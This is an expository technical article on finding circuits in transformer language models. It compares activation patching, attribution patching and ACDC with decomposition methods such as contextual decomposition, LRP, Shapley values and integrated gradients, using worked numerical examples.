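# Decomposition and relevance-propagation methods for finding circuits in transformers

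## What a circuit is, and two ways to find one

A language model predicts the next token in a piece of text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training produces the arithmetic behind that prediction, without anyone designing it by hand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what this arithmetic does. One of the main things it studies is the circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for how the model performs one particular task. Researchers usually find circuits by intervention, which means changing a value inside the model and measuring how the output changes. A smaller group of methods leaves the computation unchanged and divides its result among the parts that produced it. The two approaches measure somewhat different things and do not always identify the same parts.

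### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

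For circuits, the important thing is how these components connect. A component does not overwrite the vector it receives; it adds its own output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and they point out that at any layer it is simply the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. At one token position, layer i does this:

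r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Here r is the residual stream, a is what the layer's heads add and m is what its MLP adds.

For each position, an attention head computes a set of attention weights over that position and the ones before it. The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head also computes a vector called a value at each of these positions by applying a linear transformation to the residual stream there. It multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, and adds a linear transformation of the sum to the stream. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters any head or MLP. After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream again and multiplies it by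 the unembedding matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token.

Since every component's output goes into the same running sum, a head in layer 2 gives direct input to an MLP in layer 9, without passing through the layers between. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph. A node is a component's activation, meaning the vector or number it outputs on a given text, and an edge is the direct input one node gives another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small at the level of heads and MLPs. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of nodes and edges that researchers propose to explain the model's behaviour on one task.

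Researchers choose how finely to divide the graph. In the best-known circuit study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treated a head at one token position as a node. Their circuit used 26 heads and made up about 1.1% of all head-position pairs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used single neurons as nodes.

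### Four tasks

A circuit is defined only relative to a task. Researchers have settled on narrow tasks with a clear right answer, four of which recur throughout this literature.

| Task | Example | Right continuation | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
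| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | Probability of years above 32 minus probability of years up to 32 |
| Docstring completion | A Python function with the arguments files, obj, state, size, shape, option; its documentation has covered "state" and "size" and starts a new ":param" line | "shape" | Logit of "shape" minus the highest logit of any other argument |
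| Subject-verb agreement | "The secretaries near the cars" | "have" | Logit of "have" minus logit of "has" |

GPT-2 small is good at IOI. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. The model can also do the greater-than task from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), where its average score was 81.7% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The docstring task uses a toy model with four layers of attention and no MLPs, which is much less reliable. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* that it picks the right argument only 60 to 65% of the time, so they ran their analysis only on the examples it gets right.

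The scores are differences so that they measure the choice between possible answers. Some components make any name more likely after "gave a drink to". They raise "Mary" and "John" alike, so their effect cancels out of the IOI score.

### Finding a circuit by changing activations

Ablation tests whether a node matters by replacing its activation to remove the information it carries. The replacement can be zero, but Wang and colleagues found this noisy in practice, perhaps because later nodes depend on the activation's usual level as a kind of constant. Using the node's average activation over many texts keeps that level and removes only what varies from text to text. The most targeted replacement is the node's activation on a second, carefully chosen text, called the contrast input.

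Activation patching uses a contrast input and measures the result. An IOI pair from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, shows how it goes:

1. Run the model on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary". Record the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on the contrast input, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right answer is "John". Store all the activations.
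3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one node's activation with the stored one. Let the model recompute everything after that node as usual.
4. Record the new logit difference. The change from step 1 is the node's counterfactual effect.
5. Put the node back and repeat with the next.

Write x for the original input, x′ for the contrast input, n(x) for the activation of node n on x, and L for the task score. The effect is then

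effect(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

A large drop suggests that the node carried something the task needs. Researchers can also patch an edge by changing only what one node passes to another. Hanna and colleagues, for example, replaced the layer 10 MLP's contribution to the logits while layer 11 still received the MLP's original output.

The procedure can also be run in reverse, by patching activations from the original sentence into the contrast run. Nanda did this for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, the information that separates the two sentences was at the position of the repeated name. Around layers 7 and 8 it moved to the final position, where the model makes its prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two directions are not interchangeable. Suppose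 a node needs correct input from two heads at once. Patching contrast activations into either head breaks the behaviour, so this direction finds both. The reverse direction misses both, because restoring one head in the contrast run does not restore the behaviour. If either head is enough on its own, only the reverse direction finds them.

The result also depends heavily on the contrast input. Both of Nanda's sentences mention two people and call for a name, so nodes that only represent those facts have the same activation in both runs and show no effect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", a contrast sentence about the Louvre identifies the nodes that deal with the landmark, while the same sentence in Italian identifies those that deal with the language. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the contrast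 input largely defines the task. The researcher has to choose this input, and a poor choice gives a clear result about something other than what they meant to study.

There is a practical problem too. Each patch needs its own run of the model, so the cost of a full sweep grows in proportion to the number of components, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note. Attribution patching avoids the sweep by estimating all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the task score changes as an activation changes slightly:

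estimated effect(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

The estimate is the change in activation times the gradient. If a neuron's activation would fall from 2.0 to 0.5 under the contrast input, and the score rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimate is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

The drawback is that the formula treats the model as linear between the two activations. Nanda found the estimate decent for small activations, such as single head outputs, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) applied the formula to edges and kept the ones with the largest scores, a method known as edge attribution patching. On the docstring task, its scores correlated rather weakly with those from real patching (R² of 0.27)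 and were too large by a factor of about two. Yet on the IOI and greater-than tasks, its circuits matched the ones people had found by hand more closely than did the circuits from ACDC, the standard algorithm built on real patching.

ACDC starts at the output and works backward through the graph. It sets one edge at a time to its value on the contrast input and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions barely change. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and Conmy and colleagues report that earlier manual work had found all 68.

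### Faithfulness

Any of these procedures will return some subgraph, so there has to be a check on whether it does the job. The usual one is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the task score survives. With m for the average task score, C for the circuit, M for the full model and ∅ for the model with everything ablated,

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone scores as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it scores no better than the model with all heads ablated. In the docstring model, Hsu and colleagues measured 3.661 for the full model, −2.095 with all heads ablated, and 2.884 for the circuit that people had found by hand, which gives that circuit a faithfulness of about 0.87. The value can exceed 1 because some heads reduce the model's score, so a circuit that omits them can score higher than the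 whole model.

Faithfulness depends on the kind of ablation and on whether the test keeps only the circuit's own edges or every edge that leaves one of its nodes, and papers differ on both. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that the second, looser test can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They ran ACDC on a simple copying task in five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were, and obtained 75 circuits. The circuits differed in structure but worked about as well on each other's inputs as on their own. So two methods can return different edges without either being wrong. A method can also do well on overlap with a known circuit and poorly on faithfulness, or the reverse.

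### Dividing the sum instead

The residual stream offers another way in. Since it is a sum, one can ask how much each term supplied, and this requires no change to the model at all. Take the last position in the IOI sentence. The final residual stream there is the embedding plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which makes 157 terms. The unembedding is linear, so the task score splits the same way:

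logit("Mary") − logit("John") = (c₁·u + c₂·u + … + c₁₅₇·u) / s + constant

Each c is what one component added, u holds the fixed weights that separate the two names' logits, and s is the number the final layer normalization divides by on this input. If we take s as given, each component has a definite share of the score, called its contribution, and a single forward pass gives all the contributions.

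Methods that divide up a sum are attractive partly because they are fast, but *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) emphasizes their coverage just as much. They can be applied to any prediction on any text, whereas patching requires people to write sentence templates and matching contrast inputs, which limits it to a few tidy tasks. Not all of these methods get the full benefit, though. Hsu and colleagues still average over IOI sentences with random names to decide which part of a head's output counts as relevant.

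The equation above credits a component only for what it adds directly to the final position, but the rest of the network is not a sum. In the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, some heads copy the right name to the output, while others act earlier by steering the copying heads' attention away from the repeated name. To credit these earlier heads, a method has to trace the score back through the attention weights, which depend on many inputs together through products and a nonlinear function. MLPs and layer normalization pose the same problem, since a product of two inputs has no obvious split between the two. Even a sensible share of the output may not equal the change that removing the component would cause.

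Three families of methods handle the nonlinear steps differently. Contextual decomposition splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, and carries both forward through the network. Information flow routes work backward from the prediction, keeping at each residual-stream state only the incoming vectors that account for enough of it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward, but it passes down shares of the output score, under rules designed to keep the total the same at every layer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to help narrow the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B to one attention head and 18 neurons.

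## Dividing a nonlinear result among its inputs

Suppose the input to some component is the sum of two parts, p and q. Here p might be the output of one earlier attention head, and q everything else in the residual stream. If the component multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, each part has a term of its own:

W(p + q) = Wp + Wq

For a nonlinear function f, the separate results usually do not add up to the joint one. The difference is the interaction term. For a function with f(0) = 0, it is

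I = f(p + q) − f(p) − f(q)

This interaction term exists only because both parts are present, so it belongs to neither alone. A method whose scores must sum to f(p + q) still has to include it in at least one score. In a transformer, interaction terms come from products, activation functions, softmax and normalization, and the methods differ mainly in their conventions for these four operations.

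### Biases

Linear layers are not quite free of the problem, because most of them also add a constant vector, the bias, which comes from neither part. Take a neuron that receives 6 from one part, −2 from the other and 4 from its bias, for a total of 8. There are at least four ways to handle the 4:

| Treatment of the bias | Part supplying 6 | Part supplying −2 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it as a separate share | 6 | −2 | 4 |
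| Divide it equally | 8 | 0 | none |
| Divide it by the size of each part's term | 9 | −1 | none |
| Leave it out and scale up the parts | 12 | −4 | none |

Every row sums to 8. The original form of LRP kept a separate share for the bias, treating it as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1 (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024, *AttnLRP*). CD-T splits the bias in proportion to size, a rule that Hsu and colleagues took from earlier work on contextual decomposition.

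If the bias gets a separate share, the input tokens' scores differ from the output by the amount the biases absorb. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) use this to test LRP code. When all the biases are set to zero, the token scores should sum exactly to the logit. Scaling up the parts to cover the bias avoids the gap, but can produce very large shares when the parts nearly cancel. If the parts supplied 6 and −5.9 and the bias supplied 4, the output would be 4.1, and the parts' shares would be 246 and −241.9.

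The same problem arises with anything else that enters the model but isn't counted as a part. LRP methods for transformers had ignored positional encodings, which mark each token's position in the text. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that conservation failed as a result.

### Products

Attention multiplies values by attention weights, and it computes the weights from products of two further vectors, queries and keys. Many recent models also have gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed copies of the input. A small example is enough to show the choices:

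(2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 12

Suppose 2 and 3 are the parts of interest, perhaps because both come from the same earlier head, and the two 1s are the rest. The 6 comes from the parts of interest alone, and the final 1 comes from the rest alone. The middle terms, 2·1 and 1·3, are interactions and sum to 5.

CD-T assigns all interactions to the rest. Hsu and colleagues count a term as relevant only if it depends solely on the relevant part. The parts of interest then get 6 and the rest gets 6. These two scores always sum to the total, since the rest is defined as whatever remains. But scores from separate runs may not sum to the total. If the 1s had been the parts of interest, they would have got 1, and 6 + 1 leaves out the 5 that comes from interactions.

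Another convention splits interactions equally. Writing a and b for the parts of interest and a′ and b′ for the rest, the parts of interest get

ab + ½(ab′ + a′b) = 6 + 2.5 = 8.5

and the rest gets 3.5. AttnLRP arrives at the same numbers from the other end. It gives each factor half of the 12 and then divides within the factor, so the 2 gets two-thirds of 6 and the 3 gets three-quarters of 6, which makes 4 + 4.5.

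Freezing treats one factor as a constant, which makes the product linear in the other. In (2 + 1)(3 + 1) = 12, freezing the left factor at 3 gives the right factor's parts 3·3 = 9 and 3·1 = 3. Freezing the right factor at 4 gives the left factor's parts 4·2 = 8 and 4·1 = 4. The credit sums to 12 either way, but the frozen factor gets none. In attention, the usual rule, which Arras and colleagues call "signal-take-all", is to freeze the weight and credit the value. Under this rule, the heads in the IOI circuit that steer attention get no credit for doing so.

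A method can also leave the interaction undivided and report it as a separate item. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, point out that investment analysts do this when they explain a portfolio's performance by how it allocated money, which assets it held, and a leftover term that multiplies the differences in these two factors. They comment that the leftover term makes the sum correct but offers no insight.

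Equal splitting has a flaw that appears only with three or more factors. The scores depend on how the factors are grouped, even though the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example 2·3·4 = 24. If the network computes (2·3)·4, splitting in half at each step gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2·(3·4), the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The paper also reports that the two groupings produced different scores in small attention networks that had no softmax and were trained on images of handwritten digits.

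Multiplying each input by its gradient avoids the dependence on brackets, but it does not conserve the total. In (2 + 1)(3 + 1), the gradient is 4 for the left factor and 3 for the right. The parts of interest get 2·4 + 3·3 = 17 and the rest gets 1·4 + 1·3 = 7. The total is 24, twice the real output, because every term in the expansion counts once for each of its two factors. Arora and colleagues derive the general result from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. If scaling all inputs by α scales the output by αᵏ, then input times gradient sums to k times the output. A product of two factors has k = 2, so the "half rule" in RelP halves the gradient at each such product. This restores the total and brings the parts of interest back to 8.5.

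Deletion gives a different number from any of these. Setting both the 2 and the 3 to zero leaves 1·1 = 1, so the result changes by 11, which includes every interaction involving the parts of interest. Deleting the rest instead leaves 2·3 = 6, a change of 6. The two changes sum to 17 rather than 12 because both include the 5.

### Activation functions

The simplest activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a neuron's input is the sum of two parts, 3 and −2, so its input and output are both 1. ReLU acts like a gate that is open for this input. Freezing the gate open makes ReLU the identity function, so the parts contribute 3 and −2 to the output. Deleting the 3 instead makes the input −2, which closes the gate and lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the part that contributed 3 has a counterfactual effect of 1.

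Smooth activation functions are not simply open or closed, but they can be treated the same way. SiLU, which many current models use, multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues hold σ(z) constant. If z = 1 is the sum of 3 and −2, σ(z) is about 0.73, so the parts contribute 2.19 and −1.46, which sum to the output of 0.73. The true gradient at z = 1 is about 0.93 because σ(z) rises with z, and multiplying the parts by that gradient would give a total of 0.93 instead of 0.73.

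### Averaging over orders

Game theory offers a more principled answer. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide the earnings of a group among its members when what each member adds depends on who else is there. In a network, the members are the parts of the input, and v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are present. For d parts, the Shapley value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

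where S runs over all sets that do not contain i. In words, add the parts one at a time, note how much the output changes when part i arrives, and average this over every possible order.

The ReLU's two inputs can be added in two orders. If the 3 comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3. If the −2 comes first, the output stays at 0, and adding the 3 then raises it only to 1. The 3 therefore gets the average of these two increases, which is 2. By the same calculation the −2 gets −1, and the two scores sum to the output of 1. In the product, the parts of interest contribute 6 when added first and 11 when added last, which again averages to 8.5. The convention of giving interactions to the rest amounts to always adding the parts of interest first, while deletion measures what they contribute when added last.

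Shapley justified this average by showing that no other rule has all four of these properties: the shares sum to the total; parts that play identical roles get equal shares; a part that never changes the output gets nothing; and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares for each game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, presents this uniqueness theorem and traces how later work on neural networks adapted its axioms.

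*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the computation needed for an exact Shapley value grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The 157 terms of GPT-2 small's final residual stream have about 10⁴⁷ subsets. Circuit methods can therefore use the exact calculation for only a handful of parts at a time, such as one relevant part and one remainder.

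### Integrating along a path

Sun and Sundararajan illustrate the problem with gradients using a company that buys goods abroad. Its spending is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which sum to 130.5 instead of 86 because the gradients change as the inputs change.

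The remedy is to move from the starting values to the final ones in tiny steps. Over a tiny step the function is nearly linear, so the change divides cleanly, and adding up the steps gives scores that sum to the whole change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied this to neural networks along a straight line and named it integrated gradients:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

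Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline where the path starts, and t runs from 0 to 1. Economists had long used the same formula, the Aumann-Shapley method, to divide costs. The Shapley value also uses paths from the baseline to the actual input. Changing the inputs one at a time traces a path along the edges of a box, with a different path for each order, and the Shapley value averages each input's contribution over all these paths.

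For the product, the straight line from zero gives 8.5, like the Shapley value. The two methods disagree for the ReLU. On the straight line, the neuron's input at step t is 3t − 2t = t, which is never negative, so the gate stays open and the parts get 3 and −2 instead of the Shapley values of 2 and −1. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the two methods agree exactly when the function is a sum of products, with no input appearing twice in a product, plus separate functions of single inputs. If the function has only the single-input terms, its inputs don't interact, and *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) shows that every path gives the same answer.

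Further axioms can narrow the choice of path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan stated that only path methods satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, citing a theorem from the cost-sharing literature. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) found a gap in this and similar arguments. Attributions can be negative, unlike cost shares, so theorems about cost shares do not automatically apply to them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* later proved that, for a suitable class of functions, the straight line is the only single path that respects symmetry between inputs and does not depend on the units of measurement. This result does not rule out the Shapley value, which averages many paths. The researcher must also still choose the baseline. With a contrast input as the baseline, the scores explain the difference between two outputs, whereas with a baseline of zero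 they usually explain the output itself.

Circuits raise a further difficulty because their nodes are internal activations, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's paper gave no formula for these. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of several extensions. It moves the model's input along the path and tracks how each internal activation changes at every step. A variant that needs less computation averages the gradients first, then multiplies by the activation's total change. Another treats the activation as if it were the input. Such variants are not guaranteed to satisfy the axioms that justified the original method.

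### Taylor expansion

LRP has a justification of its own, which Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, developed for image classifiers. It approximates a function near a root point x̃, where the output is zero:

f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

Each term of the sum is one input's share. The remainder ε holds the higher-order terms, most of which involve several inputs at once. Montavon and colleagues leave it out because it is harder to redistribute. Deep Taylor decomposition applies the formula neuron by neuron, from the output back to the input, instead of to the whole network at once.

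The division depends on the root point. For the product 3·4, the gradient at the root (0, 0) is zero, so all 12 goes into ε. At the root (0, 4), the left factor gets all 12, which is the same as freezing the right factor. At (3, 0), the right factor gets all 12. For the ReLU, the −2 can be treated as an input of 2 with a weight of −1. Montavon and colleagues' rule for unrestricted inputs takes the nearest root, which here is (2.5, 2.5), and assigns 0.5 to each input. Their rule for inputs that cannot be negative assigns 1 to the 3 and nothing to the 2. Both rules conserve the total and produce no negative scores, but they make an input that lowered the output appear neutral or even helpful.

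Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the theory supports LRP much less than its users had assumed. In a ReLU network, if the root points stay fixed under small changes to the input, the procedure reduces to gradient times the distance from the root. If they vary with the input, they can be chosen to justify any explanation. The Taylor formula is also valid only when the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning that the same gates are open. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network and found that, under one common rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is necessary for being in the same region. They also note that deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness theorem like Shapley's. These criticisms concern the theoretical justification for LRP's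 rules, and the rules may still find useful circuits without it.

### Softmax and normalization

Softmax turns attention scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. When all N scores are zero, each position still gets a weight of 1/N. The scores therefore cannot account for the whole output, and Achtibat and colleagues compare the 1/N to a built-in bias. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the first weight is 0.88. Input times gradient, which AttnLRP uses for softmax, attributes only 0.21 of this to the score of 2 and assigns the other 0.67 to the bias. Of that 0.67, 0.5 is the weight the position would get if both scores were zero, and 0.17 is approximation error.

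Researchers disagree about whether to accept this loss. Ali et al. (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable. They freeze the attention weights, which preserves the total and makes a rule for softmax unnecessary. Achtibat et al. agree that conservation should be strict for operations that map zero to zero, such as products, but consider it artificial for softmax. You et al. object to AttnLRP's rule for a different reason, which is that the gradient can be a poor guide when scores are large but similar. For scores of 5 and 5, each weight is 0.5. The rule credits the first score with contributing 1.25 to its own weight, but setting that score to zero would lower the weight by only 0.49.

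Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so every part affects the scale of every other. Doubling the whole vector leaves the result almost unchanged, which means k = 0 in Euler's theorem. Input times gradient then sums to roughly zero, however large the output. Freezing the divisor solves this, and nearly all the methods do it. The formula that split the IOI score into 157 contributions also froze the divisor by taking s as given. But freezing leaves out how a large part shrinks all the others by raising the divisor.

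### What "exact" means

The table below compares the conventions on the two worked examples. Each cell gives the score of the part or parts of interest, then the score of the rest.

| Convention | Product, 12 | ReLU, 1 | Sums to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions to the rest | 6 and 6 | 3 and −2 | Yes |
| Equal split | 8.5 and 3.5 | 2 and −1 | Yes |
| Freeze the left factor, or the gate | 9 and 3 | 3 and −2 | Yes |
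| Freeze the right factor | 8 and 4 | does not apply | Yes |
| Shapley value | 8.5 and 3.5 | 2 and −1 | Yes |
| Input times gradient | 17 and 7 | 3 and −2 | Not for products |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 8.5 and 3.5 | 3 and −2 | Yes |
| Effect of deletion | 11 and 6 | 1 and −2 | No |

Papers in this field often call a decomposition exact, or say, as Hsu and colleagues do of CD-T, that it involves "no approximations". This is true in the sense that the parts sum to the whole, which distinguishes these methods from attribution patching, but it does not make the split the only correct one. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with two deliberately useless rules for dividing an image classifier's output among its pixels. One gives every pixel an equal share and the other gives everything to the first pixel, and under both rules the shares sum exactly to the output.

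More serious rules can fail in a similar way. Sixt and Landgraf describe earlier experiments in which some LRP rules for image models produced the same explanation after the experimenters replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers. Checking that the scores add up correctly can catch arithmetic errors, but it cannot show whether the scores reflect what the network has learned.

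## Contextual decomposition in recurrent and convolutional networks

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to explain how a network combines words into phrases, and to give phrases their own scores. It worked with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), then a standard architecture for language. Most methods for explaining language networks at the time scored each word and treated a phrase as the sum of its words. That works badly for "used to be my favorite", which is negative although "favorite" is strongly positive.

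### One step of an LSTM

An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. It carries two vectors from each word to the next: a cell state c, which acts as its memory, and a hidden state h, which it computes from the cell state. At step t, it combines the current word's vector x with the previous hidden state:

f = σ(W_f x + V_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)  (forget gate)
i = σ(W_i x + V_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)  (input gate)
o = σ(W_o x + V_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)  (output gate)
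g = tanh(W_g x + V_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)  (candidate memory)

It then updates its two states, multiplying the vectors element by element:

cₜ = f · cₜ₋₁ + i · g
hₜ = o · tanh(cₜ)

Each W and V is a weight matrix, and each b is a bias. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so each gate can act as a multiplier. The forget gate controls how much old memory is kept, the input gate how much new material is added, and the output gate how much of the memory reaches the hidden state. After the last word, a linear layer turns h into a score for each class, such as positive or negative.

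To score a phrase, contextual decomposition splits both states at every step:

c = βᶜ + γᶜ  and  h = β + γ

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts hold everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. The current word counts towards β only if it belongs to the phrase.

The first job is to split the gates. Suppose the phrase supplies 2 to a forget gate's input, the other words supply −1, and the bias is 0. The gate's value is σ(1) = 0.73. Murdoch and colleagues divide this by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could arrive, except that the bias always comes first, because this gave better results. With p for the phrase's input, q for the other words' input and b for the bias, the phrase's share is

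½[σ(p + b) − σ(b)] + ½[σ(p + q + b) − σ(q + b)] = 0.42

By the same calculation the other words get −0.19. The bias gets σ(0) = 0.50, since a gate with no input is half open.

The next job is to multiply out the products. If the old cell state is 4, of which 3 came from the phrase, then

f · cₜ₋₁ = (0.42 − 0.19 + 0.50) · (3 + 1) = 2.92

The relevant part is (0.42 + 0.50) · 3 = 2.76, and the rest is 0.16. The rest includes −0.19 · 3 = −0.57, the reduction that results when other words partly close the gate on memory from the phrase. Products of the phrase with a bias count as relevant. Here the bias holds the gate half open, so it contributes 0.50 · 3 = 1.50 of the 2.76.

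The product i · g works the same way, except that both factors have shares from the phrase, the other words and the bias. Only phrase times phrase and phrase times bias are relevant, which excludes bias times bias and anything involving the other words. The whole cell update has 15 products, of which five are relevant. To get the hidden state, Murdoch and colleagues split tanh(cₜ) by averaging over orders but leave the output gate whole, because splitting it did not improve their results.

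These rules can attribute the effect of negation to a phrase. Products of terms from "not" and "good" count toward the score of the phrase "not good", but they are assigned to the remainder when the phrase is only "good", because "not" then lies outside it. Subtracting the separate scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" therefore isolates their interaction.

### Tests on sentiment

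Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of movie reviews with human ratings for every phrase. They compared contextual decomposition with integrated gradients, gradient times input, leave one out, and cell decomposition. Leave one out replaces a word's vector with zeros and measures the change in the output. Cell decomposition, an earlier method for LSTMs, splits the output into a sum of word scores.

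One test compared each word's score with its coefficient in a logistic regression, a simple model that ignores word order. Another used SST reviews in which a phrase making up between a third and two-thirds of the text had the opposite sentiment to the whole review. A good method should still give positive phrases clearly higher scores than negative ones in these reviews. The last column below reports that separation as a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which ranges from 0 to 1.

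| Method | Correlation for words, SST | Correlation for words, Yelp | Separation of phrases, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Leave one out | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

Contextual decomposition did best except on Yelp words, where cell decomposition was ahead. The design of the phrase test somewhat favours it, because three of the four rivals score only words and Murdoch and colleagues had to add those scores up. Leave one out can score phrases directly, so it is the fairer comparison. It is also the only rival that can measure negation as an interaction. On phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", contextual decomposition clearly separated the interactions that made a phrase positive from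 those that made it negative. With leave one out, the two groups overlapped around zero.

Agreement with a logistic regression is a doubtful test of an LSTM explanation. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) argued in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* that an LSTM can use word order and context, which the regression ignores, so a correct explanation might disagree with it. They instead chose a task with a known answer, training LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers at random positions in a sequence. They then checked whether each number's score tracked its value. The two numbers arrived through one input channel and the irrelevant numbers through another.

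Contextual decomposition was almost perfect on addition, with correlations above 0.999. On subtraction, the correlations should have been 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, but they averaged −0.26 and −0.50. The LRP rule that treats the gates as fixed and assigns the relevance to the signal got 0.99 and −0.99. Arras and colleagues suggest that the gates were saturated (almost fully open or closed), which made the split into shares inaccurate. The network needs the gates for subtraction because it has to remember which number came first, which does not matter for addition.

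Contextual decomposition found influential words well in a sentiment classifier, even though it could misstate contributions in a tiny network that relied on its gates. When Arras and colleagues deleted the words it scored highest from SST sentences, accuracy fell further than when they deleted random words. This extra drop was 92% as large as the one they got using scores from deleting each word in turn.

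### Convolutional networks and hierarchies

Convolutional networks, the usual image classifiers of the time, apply the same small set of weights across all regions of an image. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) extended contextual decomposition to these networks to study how they learn word structure from individual letters. In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) independently arrived at a similar version, but found that it worked poorly on deep image classifiers, giving enormous scores to some image regions that should not have mattered.

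They fixed this with two changes. They divided each layer's bias between the relevant part and the rest in proportion to the size of their terms, the rule that CD-T later adopted. They also stopped averaging over orders at the ReLU and simply applied it to the relevant part alone:

β′ = ReLU(β)
γ′ = ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β)

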